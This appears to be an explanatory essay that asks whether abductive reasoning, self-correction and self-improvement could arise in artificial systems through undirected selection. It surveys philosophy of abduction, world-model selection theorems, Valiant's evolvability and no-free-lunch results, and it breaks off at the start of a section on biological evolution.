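# Could abductive reasoning and self-improvement evolve in artificial systems without being designed?

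## What abduction, self-correction, self-improvement and undirected selection mean

Human beings invent explanations for what they see, catch some of their own mistakes and get better at learning. These abilities arose through biological evolution, which had no engineer or plan. Suppose computer programs, or neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers), vary, and the more successful ones persist and multiply. The question is whether that process alone could produce a system that forms explanatory hypotheses, corrects its own errors and improves itself, without anyone programming those abilities or aiming for them.

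The answer depends a good deal on what the terms mean. People call a model "self-improving" both when it fixes an error in its draft and when it rewrites its own code, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that these are quite different. "Without design" is just as loose, since some experiments start from random bytes and others from a program that a person wrote. Each term therefore needs a definition that an experiment could check.

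### Abduction

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term and gave the inference a form that runs roughly like this:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be expected.
> So there is reason to suspect A.

The discovery of Neptune is a standard example of abduction. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was responsible, and astronomers found it soon afterward.

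There is a gap in Peirce's schema, though. He described abduction as the operation that brings in new ideas, but the hypothesis A already appears in the second line. Somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. Harry Frankfurt made this objection in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, and it is a good reason to split abduction in two. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, do so in their survey of abduction in language models (neural networks trained to predict text). Hypothesis generation produces candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection chooses among them. (The word "selection" on its own will mean the evolutionary process.)

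An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts differ. A baker's loaf comes out flat, and the baker thinks of two possible causes, dead yeast and a cold kitchen. Each cause has a prior, which is its probability before the baker saw the loaf, and a likelihood, which is the probability of a flat loaf if that cause were real. The third row of the table is a cause the baker has not thought of.

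| Possible cause | Prior | Loaf is flat | Yeast foams in plain warm water | Dough tastes very salty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead yeast | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Cold kitchen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Salt in the sugar jar | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The baker compares the two hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. Dead yeast gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the cold kitchen gets 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so their probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. Then the baker tests the yeast, and it foams. Multiplying again gives 0.0018 for dead yeast and 0.057 for the cold kitchen, which raises the cold kitchen to 97 per cent. So far, hypothesis selection has worked as it should.

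But the real cause is the jar, which somebody filled with salt, and too much salt stops yeast from working. The baker tastes the dough and finds it very salty. Dough that salty had a one-in-a-thousand chance under either listed cause, so both products shrink by the same factor and the cold kitchen stays at 97 per cent. If the baker adds the third row to the list, the same arithmetic gives the jar more than 99 per cent.

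Bas van Fraassen calls this problem "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains why the baker can't solve it by adding "something else" to the list. That would guarantee that the list includes the true cause, but "something else" makes no concrete predictions, so the baker has no number to put in the cell for how likely salty dough is if the cause is neither yeast nor cold. A careful baker might still notice that every listed cause now fits badly, which is a useful warning but doesn't show what to add.

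This is why generating hypotheses is the harder part. Bayes' rule, the arithmetic above, redistributes belief among hypotheses that somebody has already supplied. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that the updating step cannot by itself account for how a reasoner acquires new hypotheses, though a larger theory built around it might. One test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has a language model play Twenty Questions while it maintains a set of candidate answers. Strict updating could only shrink the set, and no model can list every possible target at the start, so the researchers have the model propose new candidates during the game and accept that this breaks the strict rule. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) reviewed accounts from philosophy, science and design, along with working programs, and found that none of them adequately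 explains how creative hypotheses arise.

An experiment therefore needs separate tests for selecting hypotheses and for generating them. A system selects hypotheses if it shifts its preference among given candidates toward those that new evidence supports. A multiple-choice test can detect selection but not generation. A system generates a hypothesis if it produces, or acts on, a candidate that its builders did not list and that would make the observation expected.

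Other kinds of inference and learning can look like abduction from outside. Deduction is the easiest to tell apart, since true premises guarantee its conclusion. Induction is more like abduction. From "most people living in Chelsea are rich" and "John lives in Chelsea", one may infer that John is probably rich. As in abduction, the conclusion goes beyond the premises and new information can overturn it. Salimi and colleagues compare induction and abduction on three logical properties and get identical results, and some philosophers doubt that the two are distinct at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a workable, if not sharp, distinction in which induction appeals only to observed frequencies, whereas abduction appeals to what would explain them.

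Associative learning is the most important alternative to abduction for simple evolved systems. An animal or program that has often met two events together comes to expect one when it meets the other. A baker who has seen many flat loaves on cold mornings will expect another on the next cold morning, without knowing why. An associative learner and an abductive one may behave identically in familiar situations. They behave differently when the observation is new or when someone breaks the usual connection, for example by heating the kitchen on a morning when the yeast is also dead, because past pairings then give the associative learner the wrong answer or none.

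### Self-correction and self-improvement

A system corrects itself when it detects and repairs its own error without being told the right answer. For language models, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides the process into an initial response, feedback on it and a refined response. The source of the feedback matters most. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reserves the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without external or human feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats this as the more direct test of self-correction, because a model that improves with outside help might not have found the mistake alone.

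Some cases fall between these extremes. When a program fails a test, the failure shows that something is wrong, but the system has to work out what. This counts as self-correction under the definition, but of a weaker kind, and somebody had to supply the test. A system that changes its answers at random will also fix a few errors but spoil many correct answers, so an experimenter has to count both.

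Self-correction need not have a lasting effect. A chatbot may fix a mistake in a draft and repeat it the next day. Self-improvement requires the system to make a lasting change to itself that raises its later performance. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* between local improvement, which ends with the episode, and persistent adaptation, which carries over into later ones. A system can also make lasting changes to itself without improving. Roman Yampolskiy's classification of self-improving systems, as described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), begins with mere self-modification. Its example is the polymorphic virus, which alters its own code without necessarily performing any better.

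Second-order improvement is a change that makes later improvements larger, faster or more frequent. When it repeats, it goes by the name of recursive self-improvement. The notation of Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, is useful here. They write one step of improvement as

X<sub>k+1</sub> = I<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>; Φ<sub>k</sub>)

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests and keeps the changes. In first-order improvement X gets better while I stays the same. Second-order improvement needs a better I. In an evolving population, where no individual has to rewrite itself, the nearest counterpart is evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation.

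A system's scores can rise for a hundred rounds without its improver changing, so rising scores don't show that the system has become better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) checks whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. This rules out a fixed improver but still includes one that has changed for the worse. A cleaner test is to run the old and new improvers on the same starting system with the same budget and compare the results.

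Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons, with different outcomes. In MetaRSI-v1, an AI system that updates its own data, software and model, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 for the unrevised one. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This is a second-order gain, but not a runaway one, because the gain per round shrank in both arms. The second comparison involved AIDE², a program that searches for better AI research agents. The researchers compared one of the agents it discovered with the original improver, running each three times for 50 steps. The two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell which was better.

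### Selection, and what makes it undirected

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. In short, evolution requires copying, heritable variation and differential success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, refined the third principle by pointing out that the trait has to be heritable but fitness need not be. For example, if tall parents have more children and height is heritable, height will increase in the next generation even if being tall no longer brings any advantage by then.

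These conditions don't require DNA or life. Lewontin illustrates them with test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. Nobody designed the resistant molecule, but the experimenters did supply the enzyme, the raw materials and the first template.

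Undirected selection also requires that the variation be blind and that nobody reward the capacity whose origin is under study. General evolutionary theory requires neither condition. Godfrey-Smith points out that natural selection can work on variation that already leans in a useful direction, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The distinction matters a great deal for the question of design, because a breeder who mates the fastest horses has already specified what the result should be.

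Selection in software can work with or without a target. In many evolutionary programs, the researcher writes a fitness function, a score that decides which variants the computer copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot scored by the distance it covers before it falls. Other programs have no score or target. In these, digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with errors, compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves well become common.

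### Gradient descent

Most current AI systems come from a different process, gradient descent. A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss function measures how wrong its output is. The training program uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Suppose a network has a single weight w that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right output is 6 and w is 1, the network outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is −16. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the error falls to 0.64. Training a large model repeats this across billions of weights and vast numbers of examples. In reinforcement learning, a reward for good behaviour replaces the known right answer. Either way, people choose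 the loss or reward and the learning rule, but nobody writes the solution that the weights end up encoding. Training pressure is the push that the loss or reward exerts on the weights, whatever solution results. Unlike blind variation, it moves the weights in a calculated direction at every step.

### Degrees of designer involvement

These processes can be ordered roughly from least human involvement to most. The first is random code with no score. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) fill a computer's memory with random programs, join them in random pairs, run the joined code and separate the halves again. Any copying has to arise from the code itself. The second group, which includes the digital-organism platforms Tierra and Avida, starts with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Programs with an explicit fitness function come next, then gradient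 training on a loss, and finally hand-written rules, which include abductive logic programming. Abductive logic programming searches backwards from an observation to possible causes and can be good at diagnosis, but its programmer has declared in advance what kinds of statement may serve as a hypothesis.

Experiments do not always fit at one point on this scale. Avida has a hand-written ancestor and also gives extra processor time to programs that perform certain computations, whereas Tierra sets no goals for its programs. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, start from random bytes with no ancestor, but they test each program on a mathematical task. Passing raises a program's chance of being active in a given round from 0.3 to as much as 1. The system never copies programs itself, so a program that solves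 the task but cannot copy itself will not spread. Selection in that experiment is directed toward arithmetic but not toward self-copying. It therefore makes little sense to call an experiment undirected without naming the capacity.

"Without design" is a matter of degree. In every experiment described below, the researchers supplied some of the ingredients: the substrate, the means of copying, the score, the learning rule or the starting program. The substrate is the easiest to overlook. The main language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use has an instruction that copies a byte, and self-copying programs tend to arise in it. None appeared when they tried SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which such programs are possible but need to be much longer.

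## What mathematics says selection can force and can reach

Mathematicians have studied what an agent (anything that acts to bring about an outcome) must contain if it performs well, whatever process produced it. They have also studied whether blind variation and selection could find such an agent in a feasible time. These questions need separate answers, because a proof that every successful agent has some ability doesn't show that selection ever reaches a successful agent.

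### From good regulators to causal models

A selection theorem lets researchers infer a system's internal structure from its good performance. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt at one. Regulators, such as thermostats, respond to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. The paper claimed that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be a model of the system it regulates.

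Their proof establishes much less, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. A regulator counts as good if the outcome varies as little as possible and the regulator doesn't randomise needlessly, so a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350°F would qualify. The proof shows that a good regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. But in some systems, a regulator that responds identically to every disturbance also counts as good, and nobody would call that a model.

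Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider a stronger requirement, that the agent keep doing well when the world changes. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. A change to the world is an intervention on that network, such as forcing a variable to a fixed value. The agent's optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected payoff. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the optimal policy for every such change, including random mixtures of changes, can almost always reconstruct the part of the network that influences the payoff. That part can include variables that the agent never observes.

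A simplified version of the paper's example, with invented numbers, shows how. On a hospital ward, 80 per cent of patients have an infection that no test detects. A doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the doctor treats everyone. Now suppose another team has already cured some fraction of the infected patients at random, and the doctor knows the fraction. If it is 20 per cent, then 64 per cent of the ward is still infected and the doctor should go on treating. At 37.5 per cent, exactly half the ward is infected (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), and beyond that a good doctor stops. An observer who sees only where the doctor switches can calculate how common the infection was to begin with, since 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

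Choices can also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose infected patients usually have a fever, and a nurse gives everyone a drug that lowers it. A doctor who has learned only that fever and infection go together will now treat too few people. A doctor who treats as many as before is acting as though infection causes fever and not the reverse. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* extends this idea to earlier causes, so that the agent has to know what affects its payoff, then what affects those things, and so on.

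The agent need not be perfect. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. But some of the assumptions are severe. The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, and in the original theorem its actions can't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* extends the result to agents whose actions can affect it.

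This is relevant to abduction because explanations often appeal to unobserved causes. If selection favours agents that perform well in many altered worlds, and succeeds in producing them, then the survivors' behaviour must carry information about hidden causes, even though nobody specified that it should. The second condition can fail. Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to have a causal model isn't enough to produce one, since the agent's experience may not contain the information needed to learn it.

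### Goals that take several steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and vary the goals. Their world has a finite set of states, and P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The full list of these probabilities is a world model, because it can be used to predict the effects of any sequence of actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

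Their proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 80 per cent of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must commit either to "the door opens at most r times" or to "the door opens more than r times". When r is 7, the first goal has a 32 per cent chance of success, so the agent should choose the second. When r is 8, the first has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent should switch to it. An observer who sees the switch at 8 can infer that the button works between about 74 and 84 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, an ideal agent switches at 80, which narrows the range to about 79.4 to 80.4 per cent.

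For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate P̂ obeys

|P̂<sub>ss′</sub>(a) − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)| ≤ √[ 2P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)(1 − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If the true probability is 0.8 and the agent fails 10 per cent more often than necessary in this relative sense, goals of depth 11 guarantee an estimate within 0.19 of the true value, and goals of depth 101 guarantee one within 0.06. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate model, provided that its failure rate does not rise on very long goals.

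Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a simulated world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be met at the very next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. So selection for immediate results, however intense, doesn't force agents to have a world model.

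They suggest that their theorem might explain how model-based abilities arose in nature without special causes such as a complicated social life. An animal that risks death whenever it fails has to achieve its goals without practice, which would require low regret and hence a world model. This argument seems too quick, because the theorem requires competence across a particular family of goals, and an animal may face only a few of them, repeatedly, in its habitat.

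### Bets, memory and hidden causes

Evolution and training mostly reward average performance, so assuming competence at every goal fits them poorly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret and allows the agent to act randomly. The proof depends on a lemma about a choice between two bets.

Call the bets L and R. Bet L succeeds with probability u<sub>L</sub> and bet R with probability u<sub>R</sub>. The agent chooses L with probability q and R with probability 1 − q, so its overall chance of success is

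V = q·u<sub>L</sub> + (1 − q)·u<sub>R</sub>.

The best achievable chance, V*, is the larger of u<sub>L</sub> and u<sub>R</sub>. Nayebi defines normalised regret as δ = 1 − V/V*, the fraction of the achievable success that the agent gives up. Let w be the probability that the agent places on the worse bet. Each unit of w costs the difference between the two success chances, so

δ = w · |u<sub>L</sub> − u<sub>R</sub>| / max(u<sub>L</sub>, u<sub>R</sub>).

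Suppose the success chances are 0.8 and 0.2 and the regret is 0.06. Then 0.06 = w × 0.6/0.8, which gives w = 0.08. The agent must choose the better bet 92 per cent of the time. (As a check, 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.752, which is 6 per cent below 0.8.)

Regret is much less informative when the two bets are almost equally likely to win. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chooses the worse bet has a regret of only 0.039. Nayebi therefore defines a margin m, the distance of u<sub>L</sub> from one half, for the case where one bet wins exactly when the other loses. If m is at least a threshold γ, w is at most δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). At γ = 0.3, c(γ) is 0.75. If half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.3 and the average regret is 0.06, the agent puts on average at most 0.06 ÷ (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.16 on the wrong side of those bets.

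The same lemma yields a world model when the agent can see the whole state of the world, although the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.3, an average regret of 0.06 and 400 attempts at each transition, the average error is at most about 0.18. More attempts shrink part of that bound, but not the 0.08 that comes from the regret.

Nayebi's results on partly observed worlds are closer to abduction. In a simple example, an agent faces two identical closed boxes. It saw someone carry food toward one of them earlier, and food ends up in the expected box 80 per cent of the time. The scene now looks the same either way, but the probability that the food is on the left is 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet the same way after both. Its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases then add up to 1, so they average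 0.5, and its average regret is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An agent with lower average regret must retain something that distinguishes the two histories.

Inferring a hidden state in this way is close to hypothesis selection, because past evidence has to shift the agent's choices toward one of two candidate accounts of the unseen situation. But a single switch that records where the food was last heading would be enough to pass this particular test, and an associative learner could acquire one. A demanding family of tests, in which many clues bear on many hidden states, requires a correspondingly rich memory. Even then, the candidates come from the structure of the task. The theorem therefore doesn't support hypothesis generation, since it doesn't require the agent to think of a possibility that the tests don't probe.

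An agent can bet perfectly without knowing everything a Bayesian reasoner would know. If it always backs the likelier side, it makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats this with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and zero regret, the typical error is 0.05 or less.

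Other papers cover partly observed worlds using different methods. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that randomise, showing that randomising does not let an agent avoid learning its environment. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a predictive model by restarting the world to query the agent repeatedly in the same situation.

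Nayebi also considers worlds that shift between regimes, so that the same bet is right in one and wrong in another. Low regret then requires a memory that distinguishes the regimes wherever the difference matters. An agent that isn't told of a shift may have only its failed predictions to detect it by, and registering those failures would be a simple kind of self-correction. These theorems do not require self-improvement, because an agent that had the right response to every history from the beginning would satisfy all of them without ever changing itself.

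### Counterfactuals, and what Pearl calls abduction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, such as how likely infection is given a fever. The second is intervention, such as what will happen if the doctor gives a drug. The third is the counterfactual, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl answers a counterfactual question in three steps. He first infers the hidden background conditions of that particular case from what happened, a step he calls abduction. He then changes the action and predicts the result under the same background conditions.

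Knowing the effects of interventions is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, so that the same people would recover either way. Or it might change the outcome for everybody, with half of the patients recovering only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A clinical trial would show 50 per cent recovery in both groups in either case. Yet a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case but not in the second. Nayebi proves more generally that even an agent that is optimal at all the tests, and so reveals the effects of every action exactly, need not reveal the answers to counterfactual questions.

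If the illness recurs and each patient always reacts in the same way, a doctor could tell the two worlds apart by giving the drug on one occasion and withholding it on the next. This is hardest for events that happen only once. Peirce's abduction is also broader than Pearl's first step. Astronomers could test the hypothesis of an eighth planet with a telescope, and they didn't need to know what Uranus would have done without Neptune to find it. Selection for good actions may therefore support many explanations of how the world works without forcing explanations of why a particular event happened.

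### Whether the model is inside the agent

In all of these proofs, an observer asks the agent many questions and calculates a model from its answers. The proofs don't establish that the agent itself consults that model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows a world model is encoded in the policy, but doesn't show that the agent uses it for tasks such as planning.

An observer could compute a world's transition probabilities from a table listing the best choice for every goal in Nayebi's fully observed test, even though no entry states a probability and the table does no reasoning. Such a table would be wasteful, however. A world of 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts at each transition, the test has 51 thresholds per probability, or 102,000 goals. A system with limited memory that must handle all of them would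 plausibly do better to store something compact and calculate the rest, but this argument needs premises about memory and computing resources that the theorems leave out.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, question whether having a model is a property of the agent alone. An observer assigns to each internal state of the agent a set of situations that the agent "believes" possible. The assignment is consistent if, after every action and sensory input, the new set still includes every situation that could have resulted. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator in this way. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so always "believes" that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated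 ways as clues come in.

Nayebi's memory theorem partly answers the doorstop objection. A system with only one internal state can't bet differently after two histories that end in the same current observation, so it fails when the tests include such histories that call for confident, opposite bets. To pass, an agent needs internal states that vary with the relevant evidence, though those states could look nothing like a set of beliefs or a causal diagram.

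*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a different objection. It proves that when an agent is competent at only some goals, an observer may recover a model that accounts for the agent's behaviour but is wrong about parts of the real world, and that the behaviour alone can't expose the error. The bound of Richens and colleagues is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a true probability of 0.001, at depth 101 and a 10 per cent failure rate, it allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. This matters a good deal for abduction, which starts from surprising facts, because an agent can perform very well while knowing almost nothing about the events that would most need explaining.

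*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) avoids the dispute by measuring only how much someone can learn about a world from a policy that is optimal in it, not how the agent works. Most of these theorems measure roughly the same thing. They make it hard to believe that a system could be broadly competent over long horizons without any knowledge of its world. To find out whether the system reasons with that knowledge, researchers have to alter the part that seems to hold the model and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

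### What selection can find in a feasible time

Even if a successful agent would have to contain something like a causal model, blind selection still has to find it. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) offers a way to calculate which abilities selection can reach and which are too hard.

In Valiant's theory an organism responds to n conditions, each either on or off, and an ideal function f gives the best response to every combination. The organism's actual response is another function, r. If both functions take the values +1 and −1, the performance of r is

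Perf<sub>f</sub>(r, D) = Σ<sub>x</sub> f(x)·r(x)·D(x),

where D(x) is how often the combination of conditions x occurs. The organism gains a point whenever its response matches the ideal and loses one whenever it doesn't. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement half of the time scores 0.

Selection depends only on this overall score, not on which occasions the organism got wrong. A class of functions is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any member of the class, from any starting point, without needing too many mutants, experiences or generations. These numbers may grow as a polynomial in n and in the required accuracy 1/ε, for example as n², but they can't double with every added condition.

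Two cases, each with 20 conditions, show how much the rule for the ideal response matters. In one, the ideal response is "yes" when conditions 1 and 4 are both on. In the other, it is "yes" when an odd number of them (here, exactly one) is on, which is called a parity function. The organism doesn't know which conditions count, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. The table shows how often each candidate response agrees with the ideal one.

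| Conditions the organism uses | Agreement if the rule is "all of them on" | Agreement if the rule is "an odd number on" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle column, an organism that uses no conditions does better if a mutation adds condition 1, and better again if another adds condition 4, so selection can favor each step. Valiant proves that selection can evolve any rule of this "all on" type when the inputs are uniform. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition, so there are only about n², or 400, to consider at each step.

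The scores in the right-hand column don't improve until the answer is exactly right. Any two different sets of conditions differ in at least one condition, and flipping that condition reverses the output of one parity function but not the other. The possible inputs therefore form pairs in which the two functions agree on one input and disagree on the other, so a wrong parity function agrees with the right one on exactly half of the inputs. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, sets of conditions to choose from, and the scores of the wrong ones don't show which one is right.

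Responses that aren't parity functions offer little help either. No response can reach a performance of 0.1 against more than 100 of those million parities. A computer could try a million candidates, but with 60 conditions there are more than 10<sup>18</sup> candidates. A population that tested 1,000 new ones in each generation would need hundreds of trillions of generations on average.

Parity is easy to learn from individual examples that come with the right answer, because a learner can treat them as equations and solve for the conditions that matter. For 20 conditions, 30 random examples are enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Selection fails on parity because of the kind of feedback it gets. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that Vitaly Feldman made this precise in 2008 by proving that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational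 statistical queries. In that kind of learning, the learner can only propose a function and find out approximately how well it correlates with the target. With general statistical queries, a learner can also ask about other properties of the examples, and ordinary learning algorithms can look at the examples themselves.

Feldman's later results are more discouraging, because they concern simpler rules. A linear separator adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold, much as a single artificial neuron does. According to Kanade, Feldman proved that no single evolutionary mechanism can evolve linear separators for every possible distribution of inputs, even weakly, meaning with accuracy slightly better than chance. Selection may still be able to find them under the particular distributions that an organism meets.

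Valiant's definition also allows almost any feasible scheme for representing and mutating the functions. A negative result therefore applies to every such scheme, while a positive result shows only that some suitable scheme exists, and a mathematician may have had to design it. When researchers claim to have evolved something without design, the mutation scheme belongs on the list of ingredients they supplied.

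In many situations a partial ability to explain is useful, so the parity result counts less against the evolution of abduction than it would if the ability were worthless until complete. An animal that can distinguish two of ten hidden causes does better than one that can distinguish none. Valiant suggests that biological evolution as a whole proceeds in stages, each of which makes the next target reachable, and calls this "evolvable target pursuit". Whether such stages exist for a particular ability is an empirical question, and researchers have tested this directly for some computations in experiments with evolving programs.

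Selection can also get around the limits on its own feedback by producing an organism that learns. An individual that observes separate events and their consequences during its life receives the detailed information that selection lacks. An evolved learner could in principle master parity functions that no lineage could evolve directly, but selection would first have to be able to produce the learning mechanism. Valiant's theorems don't establish whether it can, because evolvability is a property of a class of targets, and nobody has defined a class that corresponds to "able to form explanatory hypotheses".

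### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A more sweeping objection holds that blind search can't do better than chance at anything. It draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 paper *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The paper proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

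Three candidates that can each pass or fail have eight possible assignments of passes and failures. A search that tests any two of them finds at least one pass in six of the eight. Using the first result to choose the second candidate makes no difference, because each untested candidate passes in exactly half of the remaining assignments whatever that result was.

William Dembski's book *No Free Lunch* (2002) used these theorems to argue that Darwinian evolution can't produce complex adaptations without an intelligent source. The argument fails because the theorems average over every conceivable assignment of scores, and in nearly all of them a candidate's score is unrelated to the scores of similar candidates. In real environments, the scores of similar candidates are related. An animal with slightly longer legs than its parents, for example, usually runs about as well as they did. Selection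 exploits this regularity, which nobody has to design for a particular outcome. In a computer experiment, however, the researcher often chooses the representation and the score, and may have already done part of the search by choosing them.

The theorems do rule out a method that beats every other on all problems. This also limits self-improvement, since a system that rewrites its own search procedure can improve only on the kinds of problem it goes on to meet, and must get worse on others. But the same limit applies to human scientists, whose ways of inventing hypotheses would do no better than guessing in a world without regularities. So the theorems give no reason to think that people can have abductive reasoning and evolved machines can't. Wolpert and Macready also found an exception in 2005. In some coevolutionary problems, where candidates compete against one another to produce a champion,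 some methods are better on average than others.

### Adaptation without selection

Selection may not be the only undesigned process that can improve a system. Christopher Buckley, Richard Watson and colleagues argued in *Natural Induction* (2024) that some physical networks can adapt without reproduction, competing variants or reward.

The argument starts from the fact that physical systems settle into states of low energy. If the parts of a system pull against one another, it usually settles into a compromise. For example, suppose three magnets are linked so that the first tends to align with the second, the second with the third, and the third tends to oppose the first. No arrangement satisfies all three links. A large network has many such conflicts and many stable compromises, some much better than others, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

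Buckley, Watson and colleagues simulated networks whose connections behave like slightly soft springs. The network settles into a state, and while it stays there the springs give way a little, which makes the same combination of positions easier to reach again. Then a disturbance shakes the network and it settles into another state. Over many rounds, combinations that recur across the visited states become easier to reach. Because good compromises tend to share such combinations, the network becomes more likely to settle into very good ones, including some it was unlikely to find at first.

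*Optimization in "Self-Modeling" Complex Adaptive Systems* (2011), by Watson, Buckley and Rob Mills, describes an earlier model in which solutions improved even when each state was scored against the original connections. This answers the objection that the energy falls only because the springs have loosened. The result is a modest case of self-improvement, but not of second-order improvement, because the rule by which the springs give way never changes.

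The effect occurs only if the network settles quickly, the disturbances come at longer intervals, and the springs give way more slowly still. If the springs give way too fast, the network gets stuck in the first mediocre state it finds. The problem must also have good solutions that are easy to reach and share parts. Even then, the system gets better only at resolving tensions between its own parts, and a lower-energy arrangement won't necessarily help an organism find food or avoid predators. Natural induction could supply useful structure for selection to work on, but neither simulation produced a system that infers a hidden cause from an observation.

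## The evidence from biological evolution

Human beings are the only known case in which undirected selection produced general reasoning. This proves that it is possible, but doesn't show what selection contributed to the human ability to explain things, how much luck it took, or whether anyone could repeat the process in a computer.

### Peirce's guessing instinct

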